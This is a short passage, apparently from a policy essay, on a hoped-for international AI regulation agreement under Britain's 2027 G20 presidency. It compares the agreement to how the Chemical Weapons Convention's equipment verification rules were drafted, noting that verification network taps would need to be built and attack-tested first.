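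Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to reach agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 and wants it before a British AI law. It is unreasonable to expect a specification for network taps at this stage. The CWC contains only a few paragraphs on equipment. A preparatory commission drafted the detailed rules for checking equipment, and the Conference adopted them about two weeks after the treaty came into force. An AI agreement could follow the same order, but its preparatory commission would also have to get the taps designed, built and tested against attacks before the first inspection.
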